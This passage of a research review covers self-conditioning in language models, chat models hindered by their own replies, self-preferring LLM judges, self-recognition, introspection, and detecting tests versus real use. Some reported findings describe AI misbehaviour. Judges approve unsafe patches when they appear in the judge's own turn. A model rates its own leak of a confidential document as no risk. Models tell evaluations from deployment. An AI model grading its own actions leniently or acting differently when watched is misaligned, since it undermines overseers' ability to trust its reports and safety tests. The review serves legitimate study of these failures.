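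Gemma 3 12B also stayed accurate for longer when it received only its most recent turns, and the shortest windows worked best. This suits a running sum, where the model needs only the latest total from its history, but would fail in a task that depends on much earlier turns. Removing a chat model's earlier replies from a conversation is a related remedy.

Telling the models to check their previous total before each answer helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and they sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

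### Why errors might lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues score each update separately, which rules out the simple explanation that one wrong total makes every later total wrong. Suppose the true total is 39 but the history says 41, and the next word is worth −31. An answer of 10 counts as correct, because 41 − 31 = 10, even though the true total is now 8. An answer of 12 counts as a new error.

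This scoring would also penalise a model that noticed the mistake and returned to the true total of 8. Models without written reasoning would find that difficult, as even the largest ones tested could not reliably add up more than six words in a single turn. The problem is more serious for the thinking models. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which suggests that they added up all the words from scratch. But a correct total would then count as an error whenever the previous answer in the history was wrong, so it isn't clear how the scoring applied to them.

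Models carry wrong counts forward. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process a long list of records and number each reply. About 100 steps in, Serval raised the number in one of the model's own replies by 10. Between 16 and 20 steps later, the count was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. When each later message stated the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

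The model kept adding one correctly, so it made no new errors by Sinha and colleagues' scoring. A wrong number can therefore persist without self-conditioning. But this was a single error in a very easy count, whereas the running sum requires a lookup and an addition at every turn.

Serval also found errors that earlier errors could not explain. The model had to recognise codes it had already processed, and it became less accurate late in the run. Among steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, it made three recognition errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and five in 385 steps after it. These counts are small, but a second set of runs on another machine gave similar results.

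Sinha and colleagues mention both remaining explanations for self-conditioning. The model may be imitating a pattern, since language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, and a history of wrong sums is a set of bad examples. Or the model may be predicting what an error-prone writer would write next, since people who have made several mistakes tend to make more.

Some invented numbers show how the second explanation could work. Suppose half the writers in the training data are careful and get 1% of sums wrong, and the other half are careless and get 20% wrong. After ten correct answers, the writer is probably careful, and the chance of an error in the next answer is 3%. If that answer is wrong, the writer is more likely to be careless, and the chance of an error in the following answer rises to 14%. This pattern predicts a person's errors well, but a model that should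 give correct answers shouldn't follow it.

On this account, self-conditioning is a causal delusion in which the model treats its own earlier errors as evidence that the writer is unreliable. The model can see the dictionary and the words, so the writer's reliability is the main thing left to infer.

Douglas and colleagues show how a model can make this kind of mistake about its own ability. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. Starting with a diamond and choosing a heart later always loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, then imitates the winners.

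A random player who starts with a diamond wins only a quarter of the time, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, and the model also starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. It chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the rest, but if it started with a diamond, it would choose two more diamonds and win. Retraining the model on its own games corrects this, raising the share of winners who start with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

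The running-sum experiment can't distinguish a model that imitates earlier wrong sums from one that infers the writer is error-prone. Asking an unrelated question after a history of wrong sums could separate the two, because only the second model should do worse on it.

### Wrong drafts and reasoning models

Later tests show that thinking does not protect models from every kind of earlier mistake. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems along with one or two wrong solutions. The prompt told the models to check each solution before writing their own. These are some of the results on 13 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition:

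| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

Telling the models in the prompt that the draft was wrong did not restore normal accuracy on most tasks. The models also tended to reuse the draft's structure. In a puzzle where they had to combine four numbers to make 24, their solutions resembled the wrong draft more when they had seen it than when they had not.

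GPT-OSS-20B also got worse over successive rounds when it revised its own answers. Taking a majority vote among independent answers steadily improved its accuracy.

The Qwen3 result doesn't necessarily contradict Sinha and colleagues. In their running-sum task, the earlier answers were bare numbers from previous turns, which a thinking model could ignore. Qwen3 had to read a complete but wrong solution to the same problem it was solving. Most of the drafts also came from other models, so the harm doesn't depend on the text being the model's own.

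In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrong answers, presented either as the model's own earlier replies or as the user's suggestion. Accuracy on spatial mathematics problems fell by an average of 37% when the answers were presented as the model's own and 39% when they were presented as the user's. In coding, it fell by 36% and 45%. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from wrong text in general, and a self-referential shortcut explains at most part of it.

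The models often repeated the mistake they had seen. Nam and colleagues gave seven smaller models multiple-choice science questions with five earlier wrong replies in the history. When the models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 65% to 94% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from picking a wrong option at random. This suggests that the models were imitating their earlier replies when the question stayed the same. It is weaker evidence of imitation in the running sum, where copying an old total would rarely explain an error.

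Training can reduce the harm. Nam and colleagues added wrong answers to the context during reinforcement learning. When the trained models were shown wrong answers presented as their own, their accuracy was 43% higher than that of models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But they did not reliably get better at correcting themselves over several attempts.

### How much it matters in longer tasks

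A running sum leaves out most of what makes real tasks difficult. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) treats the edited-history test as more direct evidence of a mechanism than ordinary benchmark scores, but repeats Sinha and colleagues' caution that a synthetic task is not enough. They also read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. This is weak evidence, because a difficult task can cause both early and later errors.

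In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading that correlation can be. Their agent, based on Qwen3-8B, attempted household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. It succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed actions, but only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and error messages made up at least 40% of the history.

The researchers then paused runs partway through and inserted one to three failed actions into the history, without changing the simulated room or the number of actions left. Success fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered success, so the failures themselves accounted for 1.9 to 3.8 points, far less than the 33-point gap between clean and error-filled runs.

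Many mistakes also have no lasting effect. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted an error into a model's written reasoning and let the model continue. The model corrected the error in 26.9% of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45.3%, while the error led to a wrong answer in 27.8%. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examined errors in 50 failed agent runs, and found that, apart from the one critical error in each run, the agents later repaired 61.9% of the errors, while 31.4% lasted until the end.

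Self-conditioning is well established for models that answer without thinking, at least in simple repetitive tasks. Thinking eliminated it in the running-sum task, but wrong solutions still mislead many reasoning models, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only a few points. Newer models have since replaced both, and none of these experiments repeats the edited-history test on the newer models.

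## Chat models that are held back by their own earlier replies

A chat model's earlier reply can make its later replies worse, even if it was reasonable at the time. People often explain what they want over several messages, and a model that answers too early has to guess, leaving that guess in the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models do in such conversations. They split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

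In one of their problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The melting is the last detail the model receives. If it answers before then, it will probably give 60 / 20 = 3 hours. The correct answer is 5 hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12. But the earlier answer of 3 hours is still in the model's input when it works this out.

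Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% when the instructions were split across several messages. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they reached 95.1% of their score on the original instructions, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models often proposed full solutions too early and then relied on them too heavily. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

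These results don't show how much of the loss comes from the model's own replies, because information spread over several messages might be harder to combine regardless of what comes between them. In one of the remedies, the simulated user repeated all the pieces in a single message at the end of the conversation, and GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when it received the full list with no conversation before it, so something in the earlier conversation, most likely the model's replies, still lowered its score by about 14 points.

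### Deleting the replies

*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by replaying conversations with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The user's messages stayed the same, and the model wrote its final answer once with its earlier replies in the conversation and once without them. In the tool-call task, the model had to write commands for other software.

| Task | Whole instruction at once | In pieces, replies kept | In pieces, replies deleted |
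|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 82.2% | 16.8% | 54.5% |
| Database queries | 61.2% | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| Maths | 89.1% | 60.2% | 78.0% |
| Python code | 84.8% | 74.4% | 79.9% |

Deleting the earlier replies recovered more than half of the loss in tool calls, maths and code, and about a fifth of the loss in database queries. These shares are rough because the researchers scored the first column by a slightly different method. The gain in code could also be due to chance.

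The user's messages contained everything the model needed, so its earlier replies should not have affected the answer. Because they did, this behavior meets the main requirement for a self-referential shortcut, as self-conditioning does.

### What real conversations need

In real conversations, the user's messages often make no sense without the chatbot's replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models write new answers to the users' messages in 350 conversations between people and chatbots, giving the models different parts of the history. Another model, GPT-5, compared the answers.

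Quality often stayed about the same when the researchers replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary or kept only the latest exchange. Each method used about an eighth of the context. Quality fell modestly when they kept only the user's messages and substantially when they deleted the whole history.

So little history was enough partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages were self-contained. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, which a model can often follow by starting again from the user's original request. The remaining 33.1% referred back to something without giving such feedback, such as "The second one is wrong," which a model can't act on without the reply it refers to.

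The main test used the replies recorded in the original conversations, which other models had written. Another test used each model's own replies instead. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B gave better answers when these replies were left out, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave better answers when they were included.

Chat models can also repeat mistakes from their earlier replies. When a user asked Qwen3-4B for a paper on novels with child narrators, the model wrongly included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which have adult narrators. The user then supplied an essay that mentioned neither book and asked for an abstract. The model listed both books again, but it left them out when the researchers removed its earlier replies.

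A second model flagged problems of this kind in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 flagged cases they retested. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies causes the problem, not the length of the context. But this result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't repeat a mistake that is no longer in its input.

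They also built a filter that decides, for each user message, whether to keep the earlier replies. A small classifier estimates the probability P that the judge would prefer an answer written with them. The filter then calculates

P − λ × (length of the earlier replies / average length)

and keeps the replies if the result reaches a threshold. If P is 0.4, the replies are twice the average length and λ is 0.1, the result is 0.2, so a threshold of 0.25 would remove them. With GPT-5.2, the filter kept over 99% of the performance of the full history while using 87% of the tokens. The saving is modest, partly because the classifier predicted the judge's preferences only weakly.

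### Replacing every reply with "Acknowledged"

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using the same six kinds of task as Laban and colleagues. They replayed 2,973 conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

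On a scale from 0 to 1, revealing the task in pieces had lowered the models' scores by between 0.137 and 0.224, or about 0.19 on average. Replacing the replies raised the average score by only 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577, about a seventh of that drop.

The average is small because large gains and losses partly cancel out. Tool calls, which also improved in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, gained 0.223, while code lost 0.133. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149 across all tasks, and the other four models gained about 0.07 on average. A model writing code may need the program it has already drafted, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

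Among the tasks scored as right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). The net gain was 108 conversations out of 1,924, or about six percentage points. Deleting every reply removes useful text along with the harmful text, so it is a poor general remedy.

"Acknowledged" is also much shorter than a normal reply, so the gain could have come from a shorter context. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated the word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 with the repeated word. Shortening the history therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain, although the control matched only word counts, and token counts still differed substantially.

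The replacement text may have effects of its own. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), which tests models that process video and sound, replaced the models' earlier replies with correct answers. Scores did not always clearly improve, and the models quickly copied the brief format of those answers. Replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged" might likewise change how a model writes its final answer.

### Editing one reply at a time

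To find out which replies matter, Li and colleagues replaced a single reply and left the earlier conversation unchanged. They then replayed the user's later messages and had the model write new replies to them. They did this for 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when given the whole instruction.

In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one edit improved the final score. In an average conversation, 31.5% of the edits helped, 57.6% had no effect and 10.8% did harm. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation hardly predicted whether editing it would help.

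The 63.7% figure isn't a reliable measure of the edits' effect, because Li and colleagues selected conversations that had gone badly, and some of these would have gone better on a second attempt without any edit. The models ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness, but the results still varied. When the researchers repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, unchanged or worse) in all three runs.

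Each conversation also had about six edits, and it counted as a success if any one of them improved the score. Suppose the edits had no effect and each rerun had an independent 15% chance of improving the score by luck. About 62% of conversations (1 − 0.85⁶) would still count as successes.

Li and colleagues therefore added an unedited-replay control for 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. For each edit, the model also rewrote the same later replies with the chosen reply left unchanged. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.154). Of 219 edits, 57 scored higher than the unedited rerun, 127 scored the same and 35 scored lower. Some replies therefore do cause harm, but the average gain from editing is smaller than the 0.148 they found when comparing edits with the original recordings. The two figures come from different sets of conversations, so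 the difference between them is not an exact measure of luck.

In the same 40 conversations, replacing all the earlier replies raised the score by 0.358 over an unedited rerun. The gain in the full set was only 0.027, because earlier replies are most likely to have done harm in conversations that went badly, as these 40 did. Comparing against an unedited rerun removes the luck of a second attempt, but not the effect of selecting bad conversations. The full set had no unedited rerun, so some of its 303 rescued failures and 195 lost successes would probably have changed without any edits.

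All these replays keep the user's messages fixed, but a real user who received "Acknowledged" instead of an answer would probably have written something else next.

### Replies that another model wrote

If a model does worse because it wrote the earlier text itself, the same text should do less harm when it comes from someone else. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B complete maths problems along with a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0% when the wrong answer appeared as a solution in the model's own turn, and to 63.1% when it appeared as a hint from the user.

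This suggests that text in the model's own turn has more influence, but a worked solution may also be more persuasive than a hint. Nam and colleagues found about equal harm in the two positions. The model had not written the wrong solution itself, which was also true of most of the drafts that Cheng and colleagues used.

Two studies replaced a model's earlier replies with ones written by another model. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply but the last and another write the last one. They tried all 72 pairings of nine models on two tasks. In most pairings, switching models made no clear difference. The effect was statistically significant in 16 pairings on questions about a passage and in 18 on following a growing list of instructions, while chance alone would produce about four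 on each task.

On the passage questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-2.5-72B often did better when another model's replies replaced their own, while DeepSeek V3.2 often did worse. DeepSeek V3.2's performance also fell the most when Li and colleagues removed its replies, so it may make unusually good use of them.

The largest gain was 13 percentage points, when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the instruction task. Part of that gain may come from Sonnet's earlier replies, because the score also reflected how well they followed the instructions. The passage questions avoid this problem because only the last answer counted, and the effects there were smaller.

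In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped models partway through longer jobs, such as a series of related purchases. A model generally did better when it took over from a stronger one, and did worse when it took over from a weaker one. The effect grew with the difference in ability (a correlation of 0.93). The correlation was still 0.91 when the researchers compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures.

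The second model also picked up the first one's habits. Choi and colleagues measure this as

(v_swap − v_own) / (v_other − v_own)

where v is some feature of behaviour, such as the number of words in a search query. If a model normally uses 4 words, the other model uses 10, and the first uses 8 after taking over, the result is (8 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.67, meaning it has moved two-thirds of the way. After taking over from the small Qwen3.5-4B in the shopping task, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the budget and checked its work almost as rarely as the small model did.

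Summarising the history reduced this copying, but its effect on scores depended on which model had written the history. Summaries raised the large model's average score from 23.7 to 29.9 when it took over from the small model, but lowered the small model's score from 28.6 to 14.7 when it took over from the large one. The summaries may also have lost useful facts.

Together, the swaps suggest that the quality of the earlier replies matters more than who wrote them. This could explain why a model's own replies do so much harm when a task arrives in pieces. The model wrote them before it had the whole task, so they are often worse than what it could write at the final turn.

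### Training models to rely less on their replies

Two groups have trained models to be less influenced by their earlier replies, without deleting those replies. Zheng and colleagues gave the model tasks in pieces over a conversation, and trained it to respond more like a copy of itself whose input left out its earlier replies. For the final answer, the copy's input also included the whole instruction. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on tasks given in pieces rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, while its score on whole instructions hardly changed, from 79.3% to 78.6%.

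Lin and colleagues trained the model only on its final answer, using a frozen copy that received the whole problem in one message. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on maths problems given in pieces rose from 65.9% to 82.5%. After training, a planted wrong solution lowered its accuracy on complete problems by less than one point, compared with 57 points before.

Such training could also teach a model to ignore earlier replies that it needs. Lin and colleagues tested this in one narrow case, in which the model had to use information from an earlier assistant message. Its accuracy was 82.5%, the same as on the original task. They did not establish how well it would distinguish helpful replies from misleading ones in ordinary conversations.

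## Recognising one's own output, and the link to situational awareness

Even if the quality of earlier replies matters more than who wrote them, a chat model might still treat its own text differently because it can tell that it wrote it. Some researchers regard that ability as an ingredient of situational awareness, so it is worth asking how much of it a self-referential shortcut requires. Three things are easy to confuse here:

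- *Use*: something about the policy's own state affects its next action.
- *Recognition*: the policy represents that thing as its own, for example by classing a text as one it wrote.
- *Situational awareness*: the policy knows what it is and what circumstances it is in, such as whether someone is testing it, and can act on that knowledge.

A policy can use its own state or past output without recognising it as its own and without situational awareness. AD-MLP, a driving planner that takes no camera input, would do the same calculation if its speed reading came from another car, since nothing in the network marks the speed as its own. Recognition doesn't require situational awareness either. A program that keeps a log of everything it has written can identify its own text perfectly without any information about who is running it or why.

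### Judges that favour their own answers

Developers often use a language model, known as a judge, to grade the answers of language models. Many studies have found that a judge favours its own answers when they are among those it grades. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether this happens because the judge recognises its own text.

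The researchers had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise news articles from two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also supplied human-written summaries. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and asked it to pick the better one or, in a separate test, the one it had written. They asked every question twice with the order swapped, because the order often changed the answer. Llama 2 reversed 89% of its preferences when the order changed, and GPT-4 reversed 25%.

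GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. All three models also favoured their own summaries. If two models rated quality the same way, the rates at which each chose its own summaries over the other's would add up to 100%, such as 60% for one and 40% for the other. The sum was higher than 100% for every pair of models.

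The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. With 500 training articles, accuracy rose above 90%, and as models got better at recognising their own summaries, they also preferred them more strongly. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

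Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also point out that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it, so a preference is at most evidence that the model uses recognition.

### Better answers and hard questions

A judge may favour its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's score for its own answer with a "gold" judgment that stands in for the answer's true quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) measures how often a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is worse. In one of its tests, the average rates for 11 judges ranged from 40% to 68%.

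A model that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, so those high rates may not be due to self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They measured self-preference as the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over a better one, minus the probability that it votes for the other model's wrong answer over the same better one.

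For example, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers to maths problems 54.1% of the time. This was 20.0 points higher than its rate for another model's wrong answers, which was therefore about 34%. The table gives some of the other results. For the news summaries, "wrong" means that GPT-5 considered the summary worse.

| Judge | Task | Votes for own wrong answer | Difference from votes for another's |
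|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Maths | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | General knowledge | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-4 | XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Across nine datasets and 16 models, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The summary results are directly relevant to the 2024 study, because GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries less often than for other models' worse summaries. But some judges still showed a large bias on some tasks, and larger models tended to keep more of it. Some samples are also small, with only 20 maths problems for Qwen2.5-72B.

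*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a later study of medical answers, still found self-preference in every judge. Eight models each ranked a set of answers that included their own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the rest of the panel did, and the averages for individual judges ranged from 0.32 to 2.94.

This comparison accounts for quality as rated by the other judges, but not for preferences that affect both how a model writes and how it judges. A model that favours short answers will probably write them and rank them highly, even if it can't recognise its own output. The size of the bias also depends on the measure. One judge, Terra, had the most negative self-preference of all when measured by its scores, yet it ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing ones.

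### Familiar wording and "your own" labels

Another possible explanation is that a model's own text is familiar to it. This text usually has low perplexity, meaning that it is predictable to the model, because the model tends to generate words to which it assigns a high probability. In 2024, Wataoka and others found that judges favour low-perplexity text whoever wrote it. This might also explain why several studies cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favour other models from their own family, which write in a similar style.

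Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and repeat this 30 times. A simple classifier could still tell which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The same ten models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made it.

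Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The researchers then adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was. They also left out two judges that gave almost every selection one of two adjacent scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, which is effectively zero.

In a second experiment, the judges saw each selection labelled as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, and its effect was just as large on selections the judge had not made. Actual authorship had no significant effect. On research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score.

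The label changes only what the judge is told about its own past actions, not the selection or the score it deserves. The label effect therefore has the form of a self-referential shortcut, although the experiment doesn't show how training produced it. The effect also shows that a judge can favour "its own" work by accepting the label, without recognising the work.

### The same text in the judge's own turn

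Software rarely labels text this way. A model can tell what it is supposed to have written from the structure of the conversation, which separates its turns from the user's. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) used this structure to present the same text either as the judge's own or as someone else's.

In the main test, a model wrote a patch to fix a bug in a program and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other versions, the model rated the patch later in the same turn or in the next turn. Running the program's tests showed whether each patch worked.

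The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. The ratings of bad patches rose more than those of good ones.

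Differences in quality or style can't explain this, because the patch was identical in each comparison. A general effect of the format can't explain it either, because when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC was 0.99 whether or not the patch appeared in its own turn. Changing the judge might have affected that comparison, but the researchers also tried many pairings of author and judge, and the bias was largest when the two were the same model. The bias therefore seems to depend on both where the text appears and something about the text that matches the judge.

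In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the patch was in its own turn. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but 0 after leaking it. Moving the text to a new conversation reduced this leniency, but giving models more room to reason did not reliably do so.

Telling the judge in words that it had written the patch typically changed the score by less than half a point out of 10. The labels used by Chae and colleagues had effects about as small, so the two studies are consistent. The patch study also shows that the effect can be much larger when the patch appears in the model's own turn.

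### Asking a model which text it wrote

None of these preferences shows that a model can identify its own text when asked. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and others, 2024) tests this among other abilities. In its self-recognition task, a model has to tell which of two texts it wrote and which a person wrote, so chance is 50%. Several models did better than that, as St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*. However, a model could pass this test by recognising the style of AI writing, without being able to tell its own text from another model's.

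Recognising one's own text is harder when the other texts were also written by models. *Know Thyself?* (2025) used texts by ten models and asked each model whether it had written a given text. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, and most models did worse than that. When the models had to name which of the ten had written a text, their accuracy was close to chance.

St. Amand and colleagues tested up to 21 models in several formats to find out why earlier results disagreed. Models recognised their own text better when they compared two texts than when they judged one, and better when the texts were in a user's message than in the model's own turn. They also tended to claim the better text as their own, so strong models scored well against weaker writers, while weak models scored below chance against stronger ones.

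Text quality did not fully explain how well models recognised their own writing. For pairs of texts in a user's message, the researchers estimated how accurately each model would identify its own text if the other writer were equally able, as measured by people's votes. The estimate was above chance for 21 of 23 model versions, and clearly so for 17. For single texts in the model's own turn, every estimate was within five percentage points of chance.

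They then trained models to claim another model's text as their own, to see whether the models would also come to prefer it. After GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim a Qwen model's text, it ranked that model's answers 1.14 places higher on average. A Qwen model trained to claim GPT-OSS text ranked GPT-OSS answers 0.33 places higher. This is the best evidence so far that claims of authorship can cause a preference. But the effect of self-recognition training was strongest when the training questions most resembled the judging task, so the models may partly have learned to choose a certain kind of text.

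### Words that someone else put in the model's mouth

Software can insert words into a model's own turn, a practice known as prefilling. A model that detects this must somehow compare the words with what it would have written. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether the model makes this comparison using a record of its earlier internal activity.

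Lindsey gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident. In other runs, Lindsey added the internal activity pattern associated with "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the inserted word. The model then accepted the word as intended more often, and made up a reason for saying it.

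Two controls make this more convincing. Adding the pattern for a different word did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the "bread" pattern after the inserted word. The model's answer therefore depended on what its activity represented before the word appeared. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect of the nine Claude models tested, and some of the others showed a weak one.

In a separate test, Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a "thought" into its activity and asked whether it detected one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. Later studies, including *Latent Introspection* (2026), found similar detection in open-weight models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that the models it tested often detected an injection but named the wrong concept.

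Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass the injection test by detecting that something is unusual. They added a third condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in this case too. When the models could choose between "no intervention", "changed prompt" and "changed activity", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

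This objection is weaker against the "bread" experiment. Adding a pattern should make the model's activity more unusual, yet the model called the word an accident less often when the pattern matched it. However, a simple check of whether the word fits the earlier activity could explain this result. That would be recognition only in the limited sense that a program can recognise its own text by checking a log.

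Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models respond to their own text in two separate ways. The first appears without asking the model who wrote the text. They had five chat models process answers written by all five, and measured how uncertain each model was about the next word. Every model was least uncertain on its own text. The effect was absent in the smallest models and largest in those with about 70 billion parameters. A version of Llama without chat training did not show it.

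The model stays certain about the next word in its own text partly because that text contains few words that are unlikely under the model's predictions. The model keeps an internal measure of how unlikely each incoming word was, and when the researchers raised that measure artificially, the model became less certain about the next word. This mechanism doesn't require the model to represent who wrote the text, so it is a case of use.

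The other response is an explicit report. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to "think of a food", started its answer with "Haggis is", and later asked whether someone had inserted the opening. In five topics where the model could detect this, it gave "inserted" a probability of 56% to 99%. They then replaced the model's stored results from processing the question with those from processing "describe haggis". The probability fell below 1% in four of the five topics and to 16% in the fifth.

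The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to compare the question with the answer only when it has to report. The part of the replacement that involved surprise did not change the report, and the rest produced the full effect on its own. A model can therefore react to its own text through one mechanism and identify it through another. Nobody has tested which mechanism makes judges lenient towards text in their own turn.

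### Telling a test from real use

Recognising one's own text falls far short of situational awareness. Researchers have mostly studied whether a model can distinguish tests from real use, because a model that behaves well only in tests would make safety tests unreliable. The Situational Awareness Dataset includes a task that uses short excerpts from both. In 2025, Needham and others built a larger benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

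*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated this with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The transcript's score is the fraction of answers that say "test". Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

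Some of this ability rests on cues unrelated to testing. Li and colleagues compared transcripts of real use from different AI models. The average score was 0.41 when a Claude model wrote the replies, 0.53 for GPT and 0.60 for Gemini. The writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. The average score was almost the same for text from a model's own family (0.50) as for text from others (0.52), so the models were not simply treating their own family's text as more real.

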